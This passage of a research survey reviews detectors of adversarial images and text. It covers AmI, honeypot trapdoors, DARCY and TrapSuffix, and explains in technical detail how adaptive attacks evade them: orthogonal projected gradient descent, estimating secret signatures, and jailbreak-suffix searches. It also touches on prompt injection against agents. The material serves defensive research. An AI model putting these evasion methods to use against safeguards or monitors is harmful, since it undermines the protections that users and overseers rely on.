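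Tao and colleagues tested AmI on seven attacks: a patch, a pair of printed glasses and five kinds of perturbation. AmI caught 94% of attacks on average, with a low of 85% for the glasses. It also wrongly flagged 9.91% of clean face images, and 8.97% in a second set of 1,000 celebrity photographs. An earlier detector, feature squeezing, smooths an image or reduces its colour depth and checks whether the label changes. It caught 55% of the attacks and flagged 23.3% of clean images.

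All seven attacks targeted plain VGG-Face. The paper cites Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study, but it reports no attack designed against AmI and does not specify what kind of attacker AmI should stop. NeurIPS gave the paper a spotlight, and none of the three reviewers asked for an attack designed against AmI in their published reviews (NeurIPS, 2018). Their concerns included whether the method would extend to other tasks and how it would handle overlapping attributes like beards and glasses. One reviewer noted that they were not an expert on adversarial methods.

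### Twenty-five attempts per image

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) shows that AmI is not robust. The attack picks a wrong identity at random and makes an image that plain VGG-Face assigns to that identity with high confidence. If the second network also assigns the image to that identity, the attacker keeps it, and otherwise starts again. The search always succeeded, after a median of 25 attempts, so AmI flagged 0% of the final images, compared with 9.9% of clean images.

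Carlini describes this attack as oblivious. It makes each image without using AmI, but the attacker needs AmI's output, from their own copy or the live system, to decide which image to keep. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would imply a chance of about 3% each, so AmI would have stopped most single attempts. The result therefore applies to attackers who can try repeatedly. An attacker with a copy of AmI can do so in private, but a system that locks after a few alarms would hinder an attacker without a copy. Carlini expected an attack aimed directly at AmI, like the joint objectives of 2017, to be much more efficient, but did not build one.

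The missing threat model made even this test hard to set up. Tao and colleagues told Carlini privately that they had meant to let attacks change each pixel value by at most 0.01, about a third of the usual limit, but their paper never gives this figure. Carlini's attack stayed within this limit. The limit also fits poorly with the original tests, since the patch and the glasses change some pixels by far more.

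### A reply that changed one parameter

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, reran AmI's code and could not reproduce its results with β = 60. Recall was 19% and 40% in the two patch tests, where Tao and colleagues had reported 97% and 98%, and between 36% and 66% for three other attacks. To match the published figures exactly, they had to choose a separate β between 8 and 19 for nearly every test.

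The original paper does give the value 60 and says it was chosen using 100 clean images, but it never explains what β does. In the formula, a smaller β amplifies the witnesses more. The witness that grows by 20% at β = 60 grows by 46% at β = 8 and by 60% at β = 5. If Tao and colleagues did vary β from test to test, as Ma and colleagues believe, the 94% average does not describe any single detector that a defender could deploy, because the defender does not know in advance which attack is coming.

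Ma and colleagues also defended AmI. Using Carlini's code, they found four attacked images that passed the detector at β = 60. At β = 5 it flagged all four, and they concluded that AmI can still detect Carlini's attack.

This does not follow, because the search selected the four images before the change, for passing the earlier detector. There was no particular reason to expect them to pass a different one. An attacker facing β = 5 would rerun the search with β = 5. Ma and colleagues did not try this, and they did not report how many clean photographs the new setting flags. They do have a point about the older test. Carlini's 0% comes from images chosen because AmI missed them, so it is weak evidence about recall on a random sample of attacks, although attackers are free to choose their images in the same way.

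Two of the same researchers, Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, returned to AmI two years later. Despite the title, they propose no new detector. Their counts for images from the attack code weaken the case for β = 5:

| Outcome | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face correct, no alarm | 4,241 | 437 |
| VGG-Face correct, alarm | 10 | 4,948 |
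| VGG-Face fooled, alarm | 10 | 1,320 |
| VGG-Face fooled, no alarm | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 4,264 | 6,705 |

At β = 5, AmI flagged 92% of the images that VGG-Face had identified correctly. These images are failed attacks rather than clean photographs, and the two runs cover different numbers of images, so 92% is not a false-positive rate. It still suggests that the new setting makes the two networks disagree about almost every image. When Ma and Ye retested the three missed images at β = 5, AmI flagged all three, but a detector that flagged 92% of images at random would do the same 78% of the time.

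They also found that results varied with the operating system and deep-learning framework. The labels from plain VGG-Face varied too, so AmI may not be the only cause.

### What the readable neurons contributed

Tao and colleagues' own comparisons give some idea of how AmI's parts affected its performance, though they are only as reliable as the main results. When they selected witnesses with the substitution test alone, which admits many more neurons, average recall was 95% and the false-positive rate rose to 20%. When they left out the nose witnesses, recall was 93% and the false-positive rate rose to 27%. The choice of readable neurons therefore mainly affected how many clean faces AmI rejected, with little effect on how many attacks it caught.

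Amplifying the witnesses alone caught only 8% and 19% of the patches. Damping and trimming the other neurons alone caught 94% and 97%, and between 71% and 99% across all the tests, with a false-positive rate of 7.87%. Trimming the edge of a feature map has little to do with eyes or noses. A simpler explanation is that AmI, much like feature squeezing and the odds detector, disturbs the computation and checks whether the answer changes. This catches attacks that stop just past a decision boundary, but high-confidence attacks, like those in Carlini's test, lie further from it.

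On this reading, interpretability helped by keeping correct answers stable under the disturbance, but it was not what allowed the detector to recognise attacks. Tao and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which would replace the witnesses with the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

### Comparing a photograph with its explanation

Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection*, used pictures to explain a classifier's decisions and detect attacks. Their classifier compares the features at each position in an image with a codebook of reference vectors, and an image generator produces a picture for each vector. For a photograph of a truck, the picture for the most active vector should show a truck. If an attack makes the classifier label it a car, the picture should show a car. A second network compares the photograph with the picture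 and flags the photograph if the two seem to belong to different classes. On four datasets of small images, AUROC was at least 0.96 for every standard attack when the detector was trained on successful attacks of the same kind.

Unlike Tao and colleagues, they also tested attackers who knew about the defence. The first attacker knew the defence's strategy but had no access to the comparison network, and tried to keep the codebook activations close to those of the original photograph. AUROC stayed between 0.96 and 0.98. This was a poor objective for the attack, because the classifier computes its label from those same activations, so keeping them unchanged makes the label harder to change. It also does nothing directly to fool the comparison network.

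The second attacker had access to every network. It first fooled the classifier and then adjusted the image until the comparison network judged it similar to the wrong picture. A many-step optimisation method succeeded 100% of the time on both datasets for which Nakka and Salzmann give results, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). A single-step method succeeded 0% and 2.8% of the time.

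Nakka and Salzmann then retrained the comparison network on new attacks generated during training. The success rate of the stronger attack fell to 8.0% on MNIST and 27.2% on Fashion-MNIST. This is stronger evidence than the reply on behalf of AmI, because they attacked the detector again after changing it. But they give no false-positive rate for the retrained detector and no results on colour photographs. Their attack also fools the two networks one after the other. The second step keeps the image close to the one that fooled the classifier but has no term for the classifier's label, so an attack on both networks at once might do better. Any remaining protection comes from training on attacks, because the same readable codebook offered none before the retraining.

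### Explanations that an attacker can choose

Some researchers proposed catching attacks by inspecting an attribution map, which highlights the parts of an image that mattered most for a decision. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, showed that an attacker with full access can control the map as well. Their attack, ADV², minimises the sum of two losses, one for the wrong label the attacker chose and one for the distance between the map and a map the attacker chose. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, two classifiers and four ways of computing maps, it produced the chosen label 96% to 100% of the time. Its maps closely resembled those of the clean photographs, while ordinary attacks produced visibly different ones.

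Zhang, Wang and colleagues also gave the attack arbitrary targets, such as a map highlighting a random patch, and the success rate remained at least 99%. If a map fully described how the network reached its decision, an attacker could not control the map and the decision separately. They attribute the attack's success to what they call the prediction-interpretation gap, meaning that each interpretation method captures only one aspect of the network's behaviour. AmI has a similar gap, since the witnesses are a small part of the network and the attacker can use all of it.

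One class of explanation is tied more tightly to the decision. Integrated gradients gives each input value a score so that the scores add up to the difference in the network's output between the image and a baseline. With the clean image as baseline, the scores dᵢ of an attacked image satisfy

f(x′) − f(x) = Σ dᵢ ≤ Σ |dᵢ|,

so a large change in the output forces a large total change in the explanation. But the total can be spread thinly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and raising a probability by 0.9 requires an average change of only 0.000006 per value. The defender also lacks the clean image needed for this comparison.

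Defenders can partly counter these attacks. Maps that fooled one explanation method rarely fooled another, so a defender could combine several, though an attacker could then optimise against all of them. Training one map-producing network on ADV² images made later attacks easier to see in its maps. More recent work found the same problem in time-series classifiers. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026), an attack on one dataset succeeded about 85% of the time, as often as a standard method, while its explanations matched the originals far better (a score of 0.845 against 0.258). *eXIAA* (2025) describes the reverse, a black-box attack that changes an image's explanation while largely preserving the prediction. Such an attack could cause false alarms in a detector that relies on explanations.

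### Why readable features can be fragile

Research on superposition offers a reason to doubt the split between readable and unreadable neurons on which AmI depends. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ of length one, reading off feature j gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j.

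The sum is interference from other features. It is usually small because few features are active at once. But suppose fifty unrelated features each overlap with the "nose" direction by 0.1. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the "nose" reading without changing the nose in the picture. The "nose" feature is still readable on ordinary images.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this account in small networks with known features. The perturbations that gradient descent found closely matched the predicted directions, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When every feature had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. In image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output, attacks also affected unrelated classes in the predicted pattern. On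 CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation with the predicted pattern was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Superposition is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, but it is not the only cause, and how much it contributes to the vulnerability of large vision encoders is unknown.

Robustness may also make features readable, rather than the reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that training small networks on attacked inputs reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a larger image classifier, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations more accurately when the classifier was more robust, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. Attaching a readable dictionary to an ordinary encoder does not change the encoder's weights, so it leaves the superposition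 in place.

The same theory gives detector builders some hope, because Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks through superposition to activate features in combinations that natural images never produce. A detector could look for those combinations, but it would need the dictionary's readings to stay reliable under attack, and the early evidence from language models is discouraging. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that tiny changes to the input could usually manipulate the concepts a sparse autoencoder identified, while barely changing the model's own activations.

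## Honeypot networks and other activation signatures

A detector that looks for abnormal features can miss attackers who control which features their images produce. A defender might instead try to decide in advance which features attacks will produce. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) tried this with image classifiers in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*. They trained a weakness, which they call a trapdoor, into the network and expected attacks to exploit it. They then flagged any image whose activations resembled those of images that trigger the trapdoor. This makes the classifier a honeypot, a decoy that attracts intruders so that defenders can catch them.

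### Planting a trapdoor

The method comes from backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a network's training data so that it gives a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears. Here the network's owner plants the pattern. To protect a label t, Shan and colleagues blend random noise δ into a few small squares of a training image:

x′ = (1 − κ) · x + κ · δ inside the squares, and x′ = x elsewhere.

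With κ = 0.1, a pixel of brightness 200 becomes 190 if the noise there has brightness 100. Write x + Δ for an image with the pattern added. The classifier F trains on the sum

ℓ(F(x), y) + λ · ℓ(F(x + Δ), t),

so it learns to label clean images correctly and to give the label t to any image that contains the pattern.

The owner then records the trapdoor's signature, S = E[g(x + Δ)], where g(x) is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer and the average runs over many images from other classes. The detector scores a new image by cosine similarity,

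cos(g(x), S) = g(x) · S / (‖g(x)‖ ‖S‖),

which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold set on clean images. Each label can have its own trapdoor, and the detector uses the signature for whichever label the classifier has just output. Shan and colleagues planted 1,283 trapdoors in a face recogniser, one for each person, and its accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.4% to 98.8%.

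### Why attacks should land there

An attacker who wants the label t searches for a small change that lowers the classifier's loss for t. The trapdoor provides a change that works on almost every image, so gradient descent should usually find it before a natural weakness.

Shan and colleagues support this argument with a theorem, but they prove only the converse, that the classifier will probably give the label t to an attacked image if its activations are very close to those of an image with the trapdoor. They acknowledge that this does not prove every successful attack must produce such activations.

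The evidence that attacks land there is therefore experimental. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate and at least 88.3% at a 2% rate, across six attack methods and four tasks (digits, traffic signs, faces and CIFAR-10). In networks without a trapdoor, the same score did not clearly separate attacked images from clean ones, so the trapdoor caused the difference. High-confidence attacks, the kind that defeated AmI, were no harder to catch, and the detector found 97% to 100% of them.

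Removing the trapdoor didn't help the attacker either. When Shan and colleagues attacked a copy of the network trained only on clean data, at most 3% of the resulting images made the honeypot network give the attacker's chosen label. A substitute network trained on the honeypot network's outputs inherited the trapdoor, and the detector caught more than 95% of attacks built using the substitute.

### Avoiding the signature

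None of these attackers tried to avoid the signature. After a conference accepted the paper, Carlini offered to test the defence with attacks that did. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) first minimised a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the similarity to the signature, much like the joint objectives of 2017. This lowered AUROC to 0.46 against the baseline version of the defence, slightly worse than guessing. Shan and colleagues had tried the same kind of objective with little success, and Carlini could not explain why their results differed. They had reported an AUROC of 0.76 against their best adaptive attack, even with 6.3 times the usual distortion.

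A weighted sum can spend too much of the permitted distortion on one of its two goals. Carlini's improved attack works on one goal at a time. While the image fools the classifier, each step only lowers the detector's score. Otherwise, the step pushes towards a wrong label, after the attacker has removed the part of it that would affect the detector. If a is the gradient for the classifier and b the gradient for the detector, the corrected direction is

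a − (a · b / ‖b‖²) · b.

Removing the component of a = (3, 4) that lies along b = (0, 1) leaves (3, 0). This vector is at right angles to b, so small steps along it leave the detector's score unchanged. The attack reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.02 and its recall to 0% at a 10% false-positive rate, while changing no colour value by more than 8/255, the limit in the original paper.

Carlini recorded the whole session and published it as *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (2020). The session lasted about two and a half hours, including about 45 minutes spent setting up and reproducing the original results. AUROC had fallen to 0.40 after 72 minutes and to 0.017 by the end.

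The trapdoor adds an easy way to make the classifier output the wrong label, but the other ways still work. The defender can choose where attacks leave traces as long as attackers use the easiest method, but an attacker who knows about the trapdoor has a reason to use another. Blocking the other methods would require making the classifier itself robust.

### The same attack on Dense Layer Analysis

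*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) generalizes Carlini's improved attack and applies it to four detectors, including the honeypot. The selective version of the attack alternates between fooling the classifier and evading the detector. The orthogonal version also corrects each step so that it does not undo progress on the other goal.

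One of the four, Dense Layer Analysis, plants nothing in the network. In *DLA*, Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) joined the activations of all of a classifier's dense (fully connected) layers into one long vector and trained a second network on these vectors to tell attacked images from clean ones. The method is similar to Metzen's detector but uses several layers at once. It worked well on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it flagged 22% of clean images and missed 16% of attacks on average. Detectors trained on other attacks also did poorly against Carlini and Wagner's method.

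Sperl and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of both networks. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 84.1% on CIFAR-10, where the average distortion rose from 0.14 to 5.06. They considered this 36-fold increase a significant gain in security.

For each detector, the table gives the better result from the two versions of Bryniarski and colleagues' attack. An attack succeeds if the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label and the detector raises no alarm. Each limit is the largest change allowed to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

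| Detector | Success in earlier tests | Limit 0.01, 5% false positives | Limit 0.031, 5% false positives | Limit 0.031, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Pixel statistics | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

The sensitivity detector compares a classifier's output with that of a second classifier given a transformed image. For the pixel detector, Bryniarski and colleagues had to rebuild the system and replace a rounding step with a smooth approximation, which makes this result less direct than the others.

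These results suggest that the 36-fold increase came mostly from a weak attack. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by at most 0.031 keeps the image within a Euclidean distance of about 1.74 from the original. That is roughly a third of the 5.06 that Sperl and colleagues measured, yet the new attack succeeded 87% of the time, even when the threshold was strict enough to reject half of all clean images.

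The better version of the attack depended on the defense. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the tighter limit, the selective attack succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal one 37%. Against the honeypot at a 50% false-positive rate, the orthogonal attack succeeded 93% of the time and the selective one about 51%.

### Keeping the signature secret

Shan and colleagues assumed that attackers would have the network's weights but not the detector, and that a defender could replace the trapdoor if its details leaked. Carlini found that an attacker can easily estimate the signature without a leak, by running an ordinary attack on many images and averaging the resulting activations. Because the trapdoor draws ordinary attacks towards the signature, the average should lie close to it, and a more effective trapdoor gives a better estimate.

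Carlini also describes an attacker who can make two attacked versions of an image, with activations at right angles to each other, and submits one at random. According to Carlini, no detector of this type could then catch more than half of the attacks. This holds only if the detector's similarity threshold is above about 0.71, because a signature halfway between the two activation vectors would have a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to both.

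The final version of Shan and colleagues' paper includes Carlini's attacks and two changes to the defence. A label can now have several trapdoors, and the detector can compute its score from a random sample of neurons instead of a whole layer. In the traffic-sign network, about 900 neurons sampled from the later layers were enough to catch more than 96% of ordinary attacks. The defender can easily change the sample, and the attacker does not know which neurons are in use.

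On MNIST, an attacker who knew the full signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the original detector but only 40% against one that used a random 5% of neurons. Extra trapdoors alone made little difference. Shan and colleagues call these results preliminary, and each figure comes from only 50 attacks, ten on each of five networks.

A small example shows why sampling can help. Suppose the signature is (1, 1, 1, 1), the threshold is 0.8 and an attacked image has activations (1, 1, 1, 9). Its similarity to the signature is 0.65, so it passes. If the detector uses only two of the four neurons, chosen at random, half of the pairs leave out the fourth neuron. For those pairs the similarity is 1 and the detector flags the image. For the other pairs it is 0.78, so the image passes. Random sampling can therefore catch attacks that use a few extreme activations to lower the similarity. It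 would do little against an attack that copies all the activations of a clean image.

The honeypot that Bryniarski and colleagues attacked ignored a random sample of neurons. Their attack still succeeded every time at a 5% false-positive rate, and Shan and colleagues confirmed that the images evaded detection. But the attacker had direct access to the detector, which ignored the same neurons when building the signature and when scoring images. The result shows that a fixed sample gives no protection once the attacker knows it. It is still unknown whether a secret, changing sample would resist attack, and Carlini did not test the amended defence.

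### Random choices and repeated attempts

In the white-box setting of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the attacker knows the network, its weights and the distribution of the defence's random choices, but not the new choice made for each input. Such an attacker can optimise against the average over many possible samples of neurons. The attacks in Shan and colleagues' tests seem to have used the full signature instead, so the 40% success rate may understate what a better attack could achieve.

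Randomness also gives persistent attackers more chances. If an image passes each independent attempt with probability q, it passes at least once in N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, which is 92% for q = 0.4 and N = 5. The real figure could be lower, because an average pass rate of 40% may combine images that nearly always pass with images that almost never do.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this effect with a defence that adds random noise to copies of an image and takes a majority vote on the label. When an attacker could resubmit the same image many times, the randomised defence was less robust than a version with fixed noise. The attacker in this paper can retry easily and without risk. As with AmI, locking the system after an alarm would remove much of this advantage, though an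 attacker could still show the image to many agents.

They also made the randomness predictable in three defences and attacked them with full access. Two remained about as robust as before. The third, which uses an image generator to clean the input, fell from 88% robust accuracy to 67% with a single noise pattern, but reached 83% when it alternated between two patterns. All three defences try to classify attacked images correctly rather than detect them, so they offer only indirect evidence about choosing neurons at random.

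### Trapdoors in language models

*A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) applies the idea to text. It plants trapdoor words in text classifiers to catch universal triggers, which are short strings of words that force a chosen label when added to any text. A second network checks the classifier's last layer for signs of a trigger.

Peng, He and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, also imitated clean inputs, searching for triggers that kept the detector's output close to its output for harmless text. With a convolutional network classifying film reviews, DARCY caught 99.5% of standard triggers but only 1.7% of the new ones, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.7%. With a recurrent network, it still caught 36.1% of the new triggers but flagged 19.6% of harmless reviews.

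Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, apply a similar plan to jailbreaks that add a string of meaningless text to a harmful request. They fine-tune a language model so that strings containing certain rare tokens look promising to an attacker's search without producing the harmful answer. The search should either stall or end with a string that the defender can recognise. Across three models and five attacks, the average success rate fell from 53% to about 1%. (The abstract says below 0.01%, which does not match the detailed results.)

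That 1% excludes jailbreaks that worked but contained a trap token. The defender could trace 109 of the 124 jailbreaks that produced harmful answers. One attack method produced 91 of the 124, all traceable. For the other four methods, the defender could trace 18 of 33. The threshold for tracing is the 80th percentile of scores on ordinary prompts, which guarantees only that at most a fifth of ordinary prompts will exceed it.

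Du and colleagues also tested attackers who knew some or all of the trap tokens and avoided them. The attacks failed on all 25 harmful requests, which suggests that the fine-tuning does more than mark successful attacks. However, the test used one model and a gradient-based method that had succeeded only 28% of the time before the defence. The adaptive tests did not include a random-search method that had succeeded 94% of the time against the same model before the defence and still got past the defence untraced 5% of the time.

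Trapdoors would be harder to plant in a vision encoder. Shan and colleagues protect a fixed list of labels, and TrapSuffix protects against one kind of answer, but an attacker can try to make an encoder produce the vectors of any picture. The defender would also have to retrain the encoder, whereas a detector that only reads activations leaves it unchanged. And a trapdoor works by diverting an attacker's search, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who writes an instruction on a webpage without running a search.

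## What can be proved about detecting adversarial images

The failure of earlier detectors does not prove that the next one will fail. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a more general way to judge a new detector. He proves that anyone with a detector that withstands every attack within a distance ε can use it to build a classifier that withstands every attack within ε/2. After years of work on robust classifiers, researchers know roughly how good the best ones are, so they can compare them with the classifier that a claimed detector implies.

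### Building a classifier out of a detector

Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as one function f, which gives an image either a label or the output ⊥, meaning "rejected". Let d be a distance between images. The function is robust on an image x with true label y if

f(x) = y, and f(x̂) is y or ⊥ for every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. The share of images that meet both conditions is the robust accuracy with detection.

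Given a possibly attacked image x̂, the new classifier g outputs the same label as f if f gives one. If f rejects x̂, g searches for any image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that f accepts, and outputs f(x′). If no such image exists, g guesses.

To see why this works, suppose that f is robust on x and that an attacker has moved x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. If f accepts x̂, the label is y, because x̂ lies within ε of x. If f rejects x̂, the search must succeed, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts x. The search may return a different image x′, but the triangle inequality limits how far that image can be from x:

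d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

f outputs only y or ⊥ within ε of x, and it accepted x′, so it must have labeled x′ as y. The robust accuracy of g at ε/2 is therefore at least the robust accuracy with detection of f at ε. g is also at least as accurate as f on clean images, because it copies every label that f gives.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits only two codewords, 00000 and 11111. These differ in five places, so the receiver can detect up to four flipped bits, and can correct up to two by choosing the closer codeword. Tramèr compares clean images to codewords and perturbations to flipped bits.

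The drawback of g is that it must search the images within ε/2 of its input for one that f accepts, which is generally intractable when f is a neural network. With ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take about nine values in that range, which gives about 9³⁰⁷² candidates. But g needs no additional training data, because it uses the detector as it is. Any accepted image will do, so a fast search that usually found one would make g practical.

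### The converse and its price

A classifier g that is robust at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at distance ε. The detector accepts an image x̂ only if g gives the same label to every image within ε/2 of x̂. Suppose g gives the correct label y to every image within ε/2 of x, and x̂ lies within ε of x. The image halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so g labels it y. If the detector accepts x̂, then g gives x̂ the same label as the halfway image, which is y.

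This construction lowers clean accuracy because the detector rejects every clean image that has a differently labelled neighbour. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on a public leaderboard correctly labels 93.6% of clean images, and 75.28% under attacks that change each colour value by up to 8/255. A detector built from this classifier would be robust at 16/255 on about 75% of images, but it would reject at least 18% of clean images, far too many for use in an agent.

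### What fourteen detectors implied

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. When a paper gives a false-positive rate, a miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error, the robust accuracy with detection is at least 1 minus their sum. On CIFAR-10, Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported at most 20%, 19% and 5% respectively for attacks within a Euclidean distance of 4.0, so the robust accuracy with detection would be at least 56%. If those figures are correct, the theorem implies that a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.0 exists, but the best one Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

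For 12 of the 14 detectors, at least one claim implied a classifier more robust than the best known one, usually by a wide margin. Miller and colleagues (2019) reported results equivalent to 75% at ε = 2.9 on CIFAR-10. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at ε = 1.45, where the best known one reached 30%. On MNIST, Raghuram's detector was reported to withstand changes of up to 8.9, but the nearest image of a different digit is on average closer than that, so an attacker allowed such large changes can turn one digit into another.

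None of these papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Most measured recall on fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats their results as if they covered the worst case. The theorem therefore contradicts the conclusion that the detectors are robust, but not the measurements.

A defender could reply that slow robust classifiers may be much easier to build than fast ones. Tramèr cannot rule this out, but he points to evidence that robust classifiers are limited by a lack of data rather than computing power. Classifiers trained on attacked images already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set but fail on new images. Moreover, g uses its extra computation only when it classifies, and the detector inside it was trained in the ordinary way.

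Passing this check is weak evidence that a detector is robust. The odds detector passed because its implied 66% at 4/255 was below the 79% that classifiers had already achieved, but attackers had found a way to get every image past it.

### The records in 2026

Classifiers have improved since then. Bunzel takes his figures from RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of four attacks. In July 2026 the CIFAR-10 records were 87.28% at a Euclidean distance of 0.5 and 75.28% at a maximum change of 8/255, and the ImageNet record was 62.12% at 4/255. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024.

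RobustBench has no category for a distance of 1.45, so it does not settle Miller's claim directly. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), a small network's robust accuracy fell from 67.4% at a distance of 0.5 to 40.7% at 1.0. To reach 75% at 1.45, the current record holder could lose only 12 points from its accuracy at 0.5. The gap has probably narrowed but is unlikely to have closed.

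Other cases are clearer. A model's robust accuracy cannot rise as the distance grows, so the best leaderboard accuracy at a short distance is an upper limit for longer distances. Even compared with this limit, the detectors of Yin and colleagues (2020), Lee and colleagues (2018), Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) imply classifiers better than any on the leaderboard.

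| Detector | Implied classifier | Best known to Tramèr | Record at a shorter distance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 90% at 0.85 | 66% | 87.28% at 0.5 |
| Lee and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 81% at 10/255 | 59% | 75.28% at 8/255 |
| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, CIFAR-10 | 80% at 13/255 | 44% | 75.28% at 8/255 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, ImageNet | 76% at 5/255 | 30% | 62.12% at 4/255 |

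At least one claim may since have become plausible. Ma and Liu's detector (2019) implies 68% robust accuracy at 1/255 on ImageNet. The ImageNet record holder has 78.80% accuracy on clean images and 62.12% at 4/255, so it could well reach 68% at 1/255.

The records may be slightly too high. All of them belong to models that use *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that suppresses small variations of features around their mean. In the paper's own tests, an attack adapted to the method reduced a small network's accuracy more than the standard attack did, though part of the method's gain remained.

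### Certified detection of small perturbations

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit succeeds on a given image. Better attacks cannot lower a certified success rate, so certified defences allow a cleaner comparison of detection with classification.

Tramèr compared two such defences on CIFAR-10. The classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues (2020) has a certified accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255. By the theorem's converse, this classifier can be turned into a slow detector with the same accuracy at 8/255. The fast detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) reaches 37% at 8/255. At twice the original distances, the classifier reaches 33% (at 8/255) and the fast detector 32% (at 16/255).

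In the same results, certified accuracy at a distance of 8/255 is 33% without the option of rejecting an image and 37% with it. Tramèr warns that the theorem is a weaker check on certified defences, because anyone with unlimited time could certify an image by testing every possible perturbation. A slow classifier with very high certified accuracy would therefore not be surprising.

### Patches, words and actions

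The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and Tramèr notes that patch size does not. Suppose patch size is the side length of the smallest square covering all changed pixels. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 20-pixel patch in the top left corner and another in the bottom right corner each have size 20, but together they have size 224. When g searches for x′ in the proof, it may therefore find an image that differs from x in two places. Robustness against one patch does not guarantee that the detector handles such an image correctly.

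A version of the argument still works for a detector that withstands any two patches. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches for an accepted image that differs from x̂ by one patch. The original x meets this condition, so such an image exists. Every candidate differs from x by at most two patches, so any accepted one has the right label. Robust detection of two patches is therefore at least as hard as robust classification under one, ignoring computing time.

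A more basic problem is that the theorem assumes the right answer stays the same for every image within ε, which can fail for text on a screen. The assumption is reasonable for a photograph of a cat with a misleading word on it, because the animal is still a cat. But changing a few words on a webpage, such as a price or a recipient's name, can change what an agent ought to do. No pixel-distance threshold separates these legitimate changes from attacks, and an agent that always acted the same way whatever the page said would have to ignore the page.

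Tramèr's argument still applies to small perturbations of screenshots when an agent's actions are open-ended. In the proof, "any action that suits the clean screenshot" replaces "the label y". If a detector ensures that the agent takes such an action or stops, for every perturbation within ε, the same search produces an agent that acts suitably within ε/2. However, there is no established record of robust agents to compare claims with. The converse fails because clicking a button and pressing Enter may both submit a form, so a detector that treats different answers as a sign of attack would reject harmless screens.

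Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, face the same difficulty in a different setting. Their attacker may submit any input, not only one close to a natural image, and both sides have limited computing power, so Tramèr's reduction does not apply. They prove that every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools all much weaker defenders or a defence that withstands all much weaker attackers. "Much weaker" means having less than roughly the square root of the other side's computing resources. The proof relies on each input having a single correct label, so that when two answers differ, at least one must be wrong. They also construct a task with many valid answers that has neither such an attack nor such a defence when the resource gap is slightly smaller.

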